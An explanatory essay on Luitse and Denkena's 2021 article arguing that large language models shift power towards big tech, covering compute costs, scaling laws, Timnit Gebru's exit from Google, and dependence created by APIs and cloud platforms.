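# "The great Transformer": Luitse and Denkena on large language models and the power of big tech

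## What does the article argue, and what prompted it?

*The great Transformer* (2021) is an academic article by Dieuwertje Luitse and Wiebke Denkena about large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Luitse and Denkena argue that these models are closely tied to the business of big technology companies and shift power towards those companies. The article appeared in *Big Data & Society*, a journal of social research on data and computing, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

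The article came from a humanities faculty. The University of Amsterdam's repository lists it under the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis, and an online index entry lists Luitse and Denkena as affiliated with the university. Luitse is a PhD candidate in media studies who works on the ethics and politics of AI in healthcare, according to the university's staff page, *D.M.R. (Dieuwertje) Luitse*. This account of the argument is based on the article's abstract and on later works that quote or describe it.

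### Language models, compute and infrastructure

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict how likely a token (a character, word or string) is, given the text before it or around it. After the words "the ship sailed into the", a model might give "harbour" a high probability and "sandwich" a very low one. It can write whole pages by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Bender and colleagues trace the idea of language models to Claude Shannon in 1949, and date the earliest working versions to the 1980s, when engineers used them in speech recognition and translation systems.

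Large language models are neural networks of a new size. They store what they have learned in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bender and colleagues list Google's BERT (2019) at 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many, and 570 gigabytes of training text. The newer models also have more uses. Older models mostly helped another program choose between candidate translations or transcriptions, whereas newer ones can summarize a document or answer questions with very little or no extra training.

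All this takes compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. Researchers often measure it by the number of arithmetic operations. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train the largest deep learning models grew 300,000-fold in six years.

Political economy is the study of how ownership and power shape what a society produces and who gets the proceeds. For AI, this means studying who controls the things that AI needs, who profits, and what power that gives them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) takes a similar approach from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that understanding a new technology requires investigating the power arrangements that allowed it to exist. In the case of AI, the research Luitse reviews in *Platform power in AI* (2024) points to large holdings of data, the money to hire and keep expert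 researchers, and ownership of computing hardware.

Luitse and Denkena look at large language models "as infrastructural components for AI research and development". Other businesses build on infrastructure such as an electricity grid, so whoever runs the grid has a say in what they can do and what they pay. A language model can come to play a similar role. One company trains it at great expense, and a firm that wants software to summarize medical notes, for example, adapts that model instead of training its own. Luitse later described models of this kind, sold as a service, as "essential building blocks for application development" that outside developers can use but cannot inspect or modify. A seller has a much stronger hold over customers when everything they make depends on its product than when they can easily do without it.

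### The argument

Luitse and Denkena start from the claim that AI research requires more and more computing power. They point to the emergence of models like GPT-3 as evidence of this in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design that underlies most large language models. According to the media scholars Luitse and Denkena, it "started the race for ever bigger models" because it kept improving with size, while older designs had not. Bender and colleagues, two of them computational linguists, made a similar observation in the same year as the article, describing institutions "seemingly competing to produce ever larger LMs".

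Luitse and Denkena draw two distinct claims from the technical history. The first is that large language models are "intertwined with the business model of big tech companies". This was clearly true of Google at the time: MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described BERT as already powering the company's search engine, its main earner. The second claim, that the models "further shift power relations in their favour", needs more support, because a company can rely on a technology without gaining any power over other people through it. For power to shift, someone else has to lose options. This could be a university lab that can no longer train a comparable model, or a startup that has to build on a model that a larger company controls. Luitse and Denkena write "further" because they assume these companies were already powerful and claim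 that language models add to that power.

GPT-3 is their worked example. They use it to show companies turning language models into a commodity, through paid access and an exclusive licence.

Luitse and Denkena are more careful about monopoly, writing only that such efforts raise "questions around monopolization and dependency". In the abstract, they assert that access to large-scale computing power increasingly divides the field, but not that a monopoly exists or that developers are already trapped. So it is fair to hold them to their claims about the shift in power and the divide over compute, and to treat monopoly as a danger they pointed to. Their caution was sensible, because GPT-3 was one model from one company, on the market for about a year, and nobody could yet know whether its business model would become the norm.

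Later writers have been less careful with the distinction. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) follow Luitse and Denkena in understanding these models as "vehicles of power" in the political economy of AI, through which big tech companies have used their resources to shift power relations in their favour. They also quote a stronger phrase about the companies as rentiers, owners who live off charging others for access. In the vehicle metaphor, the companies hold the power and exercise it through the models. But Chaudhary and Penn write about manipulation, which is power over users, through chatbots that steer what people write and buy or simulated populations on which a campaign can test its messages. The 2021 abstract concerns power over a field of research and an industry, and evidence for one kind of power is not necessarily evidence for the other.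 A company could dominate the supply of language models without manipulating anybody, and a small operator could run a manipulative chatbot on a model it downloaded for free.

### Gebru, Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Luitse and Denkena's abstract names one event, Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. They write that "critical research on LLMs led Google to fire" her, a term Google has never accepted, and that a major public controversy followed over language models and corporate influence on AI research.

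Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team. She was known for a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. The research in question was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which she wrote with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the title refers to a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

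Much of the paper is about the harm large models can do. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure was unusual because it included an automated search for the best network design. The estimate for a single training run of BERT was about 1,438 pounds (0.65 tonnes), according to MIT Technology Review, which is less than a four-hundredth as much. The argument about fairness does not depend on the higher figure. Bender and colleagues argue that rich organizations get most of the benefit from large models, while climate change hits poor communities first. They ask whether people in the Maldives should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

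Bender and colleagues next criticize the training text. Developers collect it in bulk from the internet, which over-represents young people and rich countries and contains a good deal of racist and misogynistic writing. Filtering is of limited help. The humanities scholar Lauren Klein recounts one of the paper's examples in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, written a year later. The makers of a widely used dataset removed every web page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, and so also removed pages that criticized those words or tried to reclaim them. Nobody can check what a dataset contains once it passes a certain size, so Bender and colleagues recommend collecting only as much text as a team can document.

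They also object to where the research effort goes. Companies make money from models that manipulate language well, so money and talent go to those models rather than to systems that might understand language or need less data. And because the output is fluent, readers find meaning in it that, in the authors' view, does not come from the system. The far more capable models built since then have cast the most doubt on this last claim. Luitse and Denkena's argument does not depend on it. More capable models, if anything, strengthen their argument because such models are more worth controlling.

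The trouble at Google began in late November 2020, when an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru into a last-minute video meeting, as Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru gave her version in a message to an internal mailing list for women at Google and their allies, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Management then ordered her, without warning, to retract it within about a week. Her manager was allowed to read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. By her account, she sent a detailed reply, and management repeated the order without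 engaging with it.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave a different account in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the paper fell below the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone management had consulted, and said that otherwise she would leave and work on an end date. Dean wrote that Google accepted her resignation.

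Both accounts of the timing may be true, since telling the policy staff that a paper is coming is different from giving them a draft. The two sides agree that Gebru named conditions and raised the subject of leaving. She said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, but Google did not wait. In the email that Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes, Kacholia accepted the resignation but wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of her message to colleagues were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Google picked the day and cited misconduct, which is very close to firing her, so Luitse and Denkena's verb seems fair. Their account of the cause is too short. The paper started the conflict, but the message Google cited as its reason for haste was largely about how the company treated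 women and Black employees.

Dean's complaint about the quality of the paper looks weak. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found 128 references, including several to work on smaller models and on measuring bias, which the authors judged insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the literature review. The conference also accepted the paper, and the authors presented it on March 10, 2021, as UW News announced. One of the four names on the published version is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead. By then Mitchell had lost her job too. Fortune (2021) reported her dismissal on February 19, the day Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following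 inquiry* (2021), the company declined to disclose the findings but changed some of its rules on research and on how employees leave.

The affair only partly supports Luitse and Denkena's argument. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on research into AI ethics, because many of the field's experts work for the companies they study. That is a real form of influence, but an employer could pressure its staff in the same way over a paper about any profitable product. The link to language models depends on a further point, made by Klein, that academics who want to work on these models rely on the same companies for data and computing power, and very often for funding. Even so, Google failed to stop this paper, which drew mainly on published research and so needed no company's computers. Bender had tenure at a public university, and the people most exposed to pressure were Google's own employees.

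## Why do Transformer models favour companies with large computing resources?

The Google researchers who designed the Transformer wanted translation systems that trained faster, and at first their design reduced the compute needed for training. It came to favour large companies because it kept improving as developers used thousands of times more compute to train it.

### From one word at a time to all at once

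Most leading language systems before 2017 were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a text in order and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it updates at every word. It needs the summary at the ninth word to calculate the summary at the tenth. To predict "are" rather than "is" in the sentence "The letters that she left on the kitchen table are gone", the network must retain the information that the subject was "letters" through seven updates.

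The procedure is also slow. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Attention Is All You Need* that the steps within one text cannot run in parallel, because each step depends on the one before. Engineers can process several texts at once, but the longer the texts are, the fewer fit in memory.

Their alternative, self-attention, has no running summary. For each word, the Transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To find how much "table" should draw on "letters", it multiplies the query of "table" by the key of "letters", number by number, and adds up the results. It does the same for the other pairs of words, scales the scores and converts them into weights that add up to one. Each word's new representation is the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values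 of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights.

No comparison depends on the result of another, so a computer can do them all together. In training, the full text is already there, and the network can practise predicting every next word at once, as long as a mask hides the later words from the earlier positions. (When it writes new text it still produces one token at a time.)

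In a recurrent layer, the number of steps that must happen one after another grows with the length of the text, while in a self-attention layer it stays constant. This makes self-attention well suited to GPUs, chips originally made for graphics, which do many small calculations at the same time. But self-attention does not always require less calculation in total. A text of 1,000 words involves about a million comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the length.

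Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight GPUs. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. The larger model translated English to French better than the best earlier system, which combined several models, and used about a fiftieth of the computation. A well-equipped university lab could have afforded the experiment.

### Scaling laws

Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), a team mostly from OpenAI, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it fell smoothly, following a power law, as they added parameters, data or compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%.

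Those are steeply diminishing returns. By the same formula, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. But the returns were predictable, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, found that lower loss brought consistent gains across many language tasks. A company with enough money could estimate how much a bigger model would improve before training it. A lab on a fixed budget could make the same estimate but couldn't afford to train the model.

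Recurrent networks gained less from size than Transformers did. Kaplan and colleagues found that the LSTM, the standard recurrent design, did as well as the Transformer near the start of a passage but fell behind on later words. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gap by training both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute, and they infer that progress in algorithms has helped builders with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their claims about large models are extrapolations. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

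Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and using only twice the data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) later trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute calls for about three times as much of each. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well the shorter runs could perform. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size, and outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3.

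*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the new rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. Developers now often train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because they cost less to run.

This revision removed one reason for the race in parameter counts that Luitse and Denkena described in 2021. It did much less to lower the cost of competing at the top, since Chinchilla took as much compute to train as Gopher. The savings came later, when people ran the finished model.

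### The arithmetic of GPT-3

A simple formula gives the approximate compute for training a Transformer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to six. Brown and colleagues give GPT-3's exact size as 174.6 billion parameters and its training text as 300 billion tokens:

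6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

That is roughly 14,000 times the compute of the larger 2017 Transformer. A machine performing a million billion operations a second (one petaflop/s) would need 3,640 days, or about ten years, for this computation.

Large Transformer models also need more memory than a single chip has. *LLeMpower* (Sathish, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calculates that GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. Just running it therefore requires five Nvidia A100s, a leading AI chip of the time, with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs far more memory because the chips must also store intermediate results and the pending adjustments to each parameter. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), a model with 1.2 billion parameters could be trained on one 32-gigabyte V100 chip, while a model with 8 billion needed eight. At about a billion parameters per chip,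 GPT-3 would need about 175 V100s just to fit in memory during training.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided, splitting the model across them. The chips in such a cluster have to exchange results constantly, so the connections between them matter as much as the number of chips. 175 of these chips scattered over forty university departments would be of little use. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) ran 3,072 linked GPUs at a combined 502 petaflop/s. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take about a week.

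The cost of training limited even OpenAI. A bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining the model was too expensive.

### Data and expert staff

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) names compute, private datasets and the ability to hire experts as advantages of large companies.

The argument that private data gives large companies an advantage is weak for GPT-3. Its training text came from a public web archive, pages collected through links, books and Wikipedia. Filtering the archive took skill and computing power, but no access to customer records. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) summarizes a July 2023 discussion among 27 scholars and digital rights advocates, who disagreed about the value of such records. Some feared that popular services would gain an advantage by retraining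 on their users' conversations. Others thought that user data was less valuable than people imagined, and that having the money to buy data from specialist suppliers mattered more.

Staff are harder to replace. Ahmed and Wahed argue that nobody fully understands why deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) works, so the know-how belongs to experienced people and spreads slowly. According to a count they cite, large firms hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Large models also need many kinds of expert at once. A participant quoted in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment, with separate teams for building the infrastructure, developing the algorithms and finding faults.

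### The compute divide

Ahmed and Wahed coined the term "compute divide" for the gap in access to computing power between large firms and less prestigious universities. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treat 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image recognition contest and deep learning took off. They used 47 conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published at ten AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, and compared the estimate with the actual numbers.

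| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The top two rows overlap because a paper with authors from a firm and a university counts for both. Most of the firms' growth came from such joint papers. The figures also depend on which university ranking is used. With a different ranking, the top universities gain 19 papers instead of 40, and the loss for the lowest group is no longer statistically clear. The loss for universities ranked 201–300 remains clear with either ranking.

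It is harder to show that compute caused the split. Ahmed and Wahed found that large firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more often in their abstracts, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods that need less computing power. But the institutions with the most chips also tend to have the most money and the best-known researchers, and word counts cannot show which of these advantages caused the difference. The rise of deep learning that they studied also began five years before the Transformer. Their study is therefore good evidence that deep learning divided the field, but it provides little evidence about what the Transformer added.

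According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none that came from academia. In a survey of academic AI researchers that year, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, half as many as the Transformer's inventors had in 2017, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Public machines have not closed the gap between universities, since the most research-intensive American universities took about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023.

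Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, measured researchers' computing hardware using 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers with industry authors reported more powerful equipment than those without. The median setup across all papers grew almost fourteenfold in five years, to about 1.25 petaflop/s. Even at its theoretical peak, that setup would need eight years to train GPT-3, by then a five-year-old model. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of their GPUs, so these figures are rough.

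They also found that, from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for 84–90% of the reported computing capacity but received only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Researchers with modest equipment can evidently still do influential work, but they cannot build a leading model, and citation counts do not measure that loss.

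### Does the design decide who holds power?

The Transformer makes a large computing cluster more valuable, but who gets one depends on capital, chip supply and public policy. An argument from the architecture to corporate power therefore also needs a premise about who owns the machines. Google invented the Transformer and designs its own AI chips, yet OpenAI built GPT-3, on Microsoft's hardware. The builder doesn't have to be a company, either. In July 2022 a research collaboration released BLOOM, a model of almost exactly GPT-3's size, though Sathish and colleagues list a somewhat lower score for it on a broad multiple-choice exam. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that governments provide a "national research cloud", which would change who has access to the machines without changing the Transformer's design.

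Another objection is that any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Some participants in the 2023 roundtable said that a midsize model was still fairly affordable for many companies. Friedl and Nicholas report no figures, but the estimates by Sathish and colleagues in *LLeMpower* support the claim. They estimate that training GPT-3 cost $5 million. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, released in 2023, scored slightly higher on the same exam. They put its training cost at $5.52 million, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point, since 368,000 GPU hours at their rate of $1.50 an hour comes to $552,000. Even that figure uses the hours for a version almost twice as large. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) note in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that a model that small could also run on a single GPU. These costs leave out salaries and failed experiments, and the cheaper model came from another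 technology giant.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 20,000-fold in roughly a decade, or by a factor of two to three each year. But Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain for small training runs. If they are right, most of the improvement is available only to developers who already spend heavily.

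The compute used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year, faster than the algorithms have improved. Sathish and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $100 million to train, twenty times as much as GPT-3. A university lab that wants to build a model as good as the best has to keep up with the largest budgets, and it is falling further behind. This growth matters less to a hospital that wants software to summarize its notes, because the price of a model good enough for that task is falling.

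## How does selling access to models create dependence?

A hospital that cannot afford to train a language model can pay to use someone else's. How much power this gives the seller depends on the terms of sale and on how easily the hospital could switch to an alternative. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, Luitse and Denkena's example, in two very different ways within four months. Most customers could only send it text over the internet, while Microsoft got access to the model itself.

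### What Microsoft received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It could have covered its costs by building a product, but feared that this would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, gaining what *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) called "a prominent cloud-computing customer". OpenAI would rent computing power from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, so part of the investment would return to Microsoft as payment.

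In June 2020 OpenAI launched a product, an API through which developers send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and receive a continuation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the API began as a free two-month private trial. Tens of thousands of people had applied to use it by September.

On September 22, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" in its announcement the same day. It described a licence for Microsoft's "own products and services" and promised that API customers would keep their access. Neither company gave a price. GeekWire reported that other companies could still use GPT-3 through the API, but only Microsoft would have access to the model's code and the technical advances behind it.

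A startup, for example, could build a writing assistant on the API and sell it. It could even adapt GPT-3 by supplying examples of the text it wanted. But it could not inspect the model, run it on its own computers or keep using it if OpenAI closed its account. Microsoft could build GPT-3 directly into its software and learn from the code. Its competitors could not buy these rights, but anyone OpenAI approved could still use the model through the API.

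Microsoft also stood to gain from the customers who had only the API, because OpenAI ran the API on Azure. If the startup's writing assistant became popular, OpenAI would need more of Microsoft's servers, even if the startup was taking customers from Microsoft Word.

Experts disagreed about the deal at the time. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, replied in effect that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with corporate labs. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, made the most detailed criticism in The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* (2020). Riedl wrote that anyone could download and keep earlier models such as BERT, whereas OpenAI "could just turn off API access". Riedl also worried that OpenAI would see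 every request and response, and could copy its customers' best ideas.

### The rentier claim

Chaudhary and Penn quote Luitse and Denkena's description of the big technology companies as rentiers, who earn income by charging for access. A landlord with the only warehouse near a harbour can raise the rent without improving the building, because the merchants have no other warehouse to use. An API puts a model's owner in a similar position. OpenAI trained GPT-3 once, kept the model, and could charge for each use.

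The comparison with a landlord has limits. Every request to a model uses electricity and chips, and a model loses value when a better one appears, while land rarely loses value this way. In *From human capital to asset ownership*, a study of AI and graduate work, Tholen (2026) calls AI a "productive rentier asset", a term that at least accounts for the work a model does.

In economics, rent is the part of a price that a seller could not charge if buyers had good alternatives. GPT-3's customers had few alternatives. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, nobody had released an open-source equivalent by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained the model. BLOOM, a free model of the same size, came out that July. OpenAI could therefore have charged rent for roughly two years. This does not prove that it made much money from doing so, and a product that starts as a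 free trial is a poor example of a company charging high rents.

The cloud companies fit the description better. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, argues that the quickest way to profit from AI is from the demand it creates for cloud services. A cloud company earns that income whichever model succeeds, as long as the model runs on its machines.

### Why OpenAI chose an API

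In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models rather than publishing them. The income would pay for research, including work on safety. Hardly anyone except bigger companies could run such large models, so an API would make them available to smaller organizations. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded.

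The point about size was sound, and Riedl agreed that GPT-3 was too large to move easily to another cloud. The API gave small companies access to a model they could not otherwise have had. It also made them dependent, because companies without chips or specialists gain the most from an API and are the least able to replace it.

To limit misuse, OpenAI reviewed every application before launch, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. These rules protected the public, but they also gave one company a veto over what its customers could sell. Researchers needed its permission too. Tens of thousands applied to its academic programme, and OpenAI began with "a very limited number".

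For a doctoral dissertation at Oxford, Shevlane investigated how the API came about, using 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said the API probably began in early January 2020 as an internal research tool. Staff had noticed they learned more about large models when more colleagues could try them. Then people realized it might be good enough to sell. Cameron mentioned "a slight incentive to try and make some money" and said a product would also help the relationship with Microsoft.

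Another employee, Robin, saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI had released GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in stages because it feared misuse, but outsiders published their own versions within four to seven months. Shevlane argues that an API's controls work only while people cannot get an equivalent model without them. GPT-3 met this condition because it cost so much to train.

Shevlane leaves open whether OpenAI planned this as a safety measure. It may have started mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse "coming as a bonus". The interviews cannot settle the matter, because both aims required OpenAI to withhold copies of GPT-3. It could not charge customers or cut off spammers who had their own copies.

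Safety was a reason to keep GPT-3 behind an API, but it did not justify giving a single company exclusive rights to the model. Shevlane points out that other labs could sell similar models without weakening the controls, as long as they also guarded against misuse. OpenAI's need for money explains the exclusive licence better.

### How cloud platforms tie developers in

Luitse later looked beyond GPT-3 for the same pattern across the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together held 68% of the world market. Luitse used archived product pages, company blog posts and press releases from January 2017 to April 2021, along with some media and industry reports, to reconstruct which AI services each company had added over time. Luitse identified three ways the companies try to gain power over developers.

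Luitse and Denkena trace part of developers' dependence to vertical integration, in which a company supplies several layers of a system and designs them to work together. Google designed its own AI chip, the TPU, and offered it to outside developers only through Google Cloud. It also gave away TensorFlow, a set of tools for building neural networks, and optimized it for TPUs, which gave developers who learned the free tools a reason to rent the chips.

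This tie was fairly loose. In a product list that Luitse reproduces, Google offers to train models "in any framework on any hardware", so developers could use other tools on Google's cloud. Amazon was stricter, because developers could use its AI chips only through its own software and would have to change code written for that software before running it elsewhere.

The next form, complementary innovation, occurs when a platform's basic technology supports new products in other industries. Amazon used a system called Monitron to watch for faults in its warehouse conveyor belts, then sold it to other companies for their factories, and so gained a role in manufacturing without becoming a manufacturer.

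Abstraction, the third, is the common programming practice of hiding complicated operations behind a simple command. Microsoft offered a tool for building machine learning systems without writing code, by dragging boxes around a screen. Users could not change what was inside the boxes, and they had to run the finished system on a particular Azure service. The GPT-3 API was even simpler, since customers saw only the input and output text.

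Luitse acknowledges several limits of this evidence. Company documents are "strategic and self-serving" and probably play down technical risks. They do not show how the companies control developers in practice, since those details are likely to be in contracts and terms of service, and they cannot show whether a company has broken competition law. Luitse therefore writes that the platforms "attempt" to exercise power and that their services "risk" creating lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that customers stay even when they would prefer another. The study provides good evidence of what the companies built, but to show that they had locked customers in, a researcher would have to find customers who wanted to leave and could not afford to.

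### Credits, investments and marketplaces

*Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) extended this work to the companies' investments and online shops. It describes how dependence can begin before a customer pays anything. All three cloud companies run programmes that give AI startups free computing credits, training and technical advice. A startup that spends its first year on free Azure credits will probably have written much of its software for Azure by the time it has to pay.

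They also found that Microsoft had spent more than $188 billion on 214 acquisitions, Google $41.8 billion on 260 and Amazon $36.9 billion on 99. These totals do not separate AI companies from others, so they show how much the three can spend but not how much of that went to AI companies. The partnerships are better evidence of dependence. Anthropic and Cohere, which develop language models, had made Google their preferred cloud provider, and Stability AI, best known for image generation, had chosen Amazon. Like OpenAI, these developers were building leading models on machines owned by much larger companies.

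Each cloud company also runs a marketplace where other businesses sell software for its platform. In June 2023, Amazon's and Microsoft's each listed between 33,000 and 40,000 products, and Google's listed about 6,400. AI was still a small part of these marketplaces, as only 6 to 10% of the products mentioned AI or machine learning. But running them gave the cloud companies what van der Vlist and colleagues call a "dual power", over both the machines and the marketplace. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, offers Amazon's own Titan models alongside Anthropic's, so Amazon competes with Anthropic while also selling access to Anthropic's models.

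The cloud companies also depend on others. Nvidia controlled more than 80% of the world market for GPUs, which is one reason Google and Amazon design their own chips. Cloud customers have fewer ways to reduce their dependence. An outage in Amazon's cloud on June 13, 2023, disrupted businesses as different as McDonald's, Reddit and the Associated Press.

### Are language models platforms?

In this literature, a platform is a system on which other people build their own products or do business, such as a phone's operating system with its app store. In *Foundation models are platform models*, Burkhardt and Rieder (2024) argue that prompting turns large models into platforms. A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and it can serve as a simple program. To make GPT-3 translate, a developer could write "sea otter" with its French equivalent, followed by the next phrase to translate. The same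 model could correct grammar if the prompt contained corrected sentences instead.

Burkhardt and Rieder link prompting to a change in costs, to centralization and to lock-in. The hospital illustrates the change in costs. Before prompting, it might have had to collect thousands of labelled notes and train its own model, which was expensive at the start but left it with a model it owned. With prompting, it can begin in an afternoon, but it owns only the prompt and pays for every note the model processes.

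The effect of prompting on lock-in is less clear. Because a prompt is written in ordinary language, the hospital can send the same instructions to another company's model. Although prompting made customers need a large model, it may have left them less dependent on any particular one.

In *Some thoughts on the emerging platform economies of generative AI*, Mark Carrigan, who writes about AI in universities, agreed that OpenAI was trying to create a platform economy but warned against treating it as an established fact. He was responding to the education researcher Carlo Perrotta, who argued that OpenAI was building a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors, out of paid licences, services for large organizations and a shop for custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up for a particular task). Carrigan wrote that few people seemed to use custom GPTs and that it was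 usually quicker to ask the ordinary model. OpenAI also kept adding their functions to its main product. Carrigan had relied on a custom GPT to draw flow charts until GPT-4o could do it just as well.

Carrigan's evidence is personal experience, since OpenAI published no usage figures. The flow charts also partly support Riedl's fear from 2020, because a developer clearly loses something when OpenAI absorbs its product. Still, Carrigan usefully distinguishes dependence on chatbots from dependence on one supplier. Universities that build courses and working habits around chatbots are making the technology permanent, but they may still be free to replace ChatGPT with Claude.

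### What it costs to switch

GPT-3's first customers had no comparable model to switch to. Customers now have a choice of suppliers, and the programmer George Hotz argues that switching between them is easy. In geohot (2026), *The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class*, Hotz recalls fearing that companies would build models deep into phones and operating systems, where they would be hard to replace. Instead, the interface remained simple text input and output, and services such as OpenRouter sell access to many companies' models in one place.

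The market has also put pressure on OpenAI's original policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company was "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. The article also quoted Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks as saying that value was moving from the models to the systems organizations use to adapt them. Databricks sells such systems, so Rao had an interest in making this claim, but customers who can easily replace a model do have less reason to pay extra for it.

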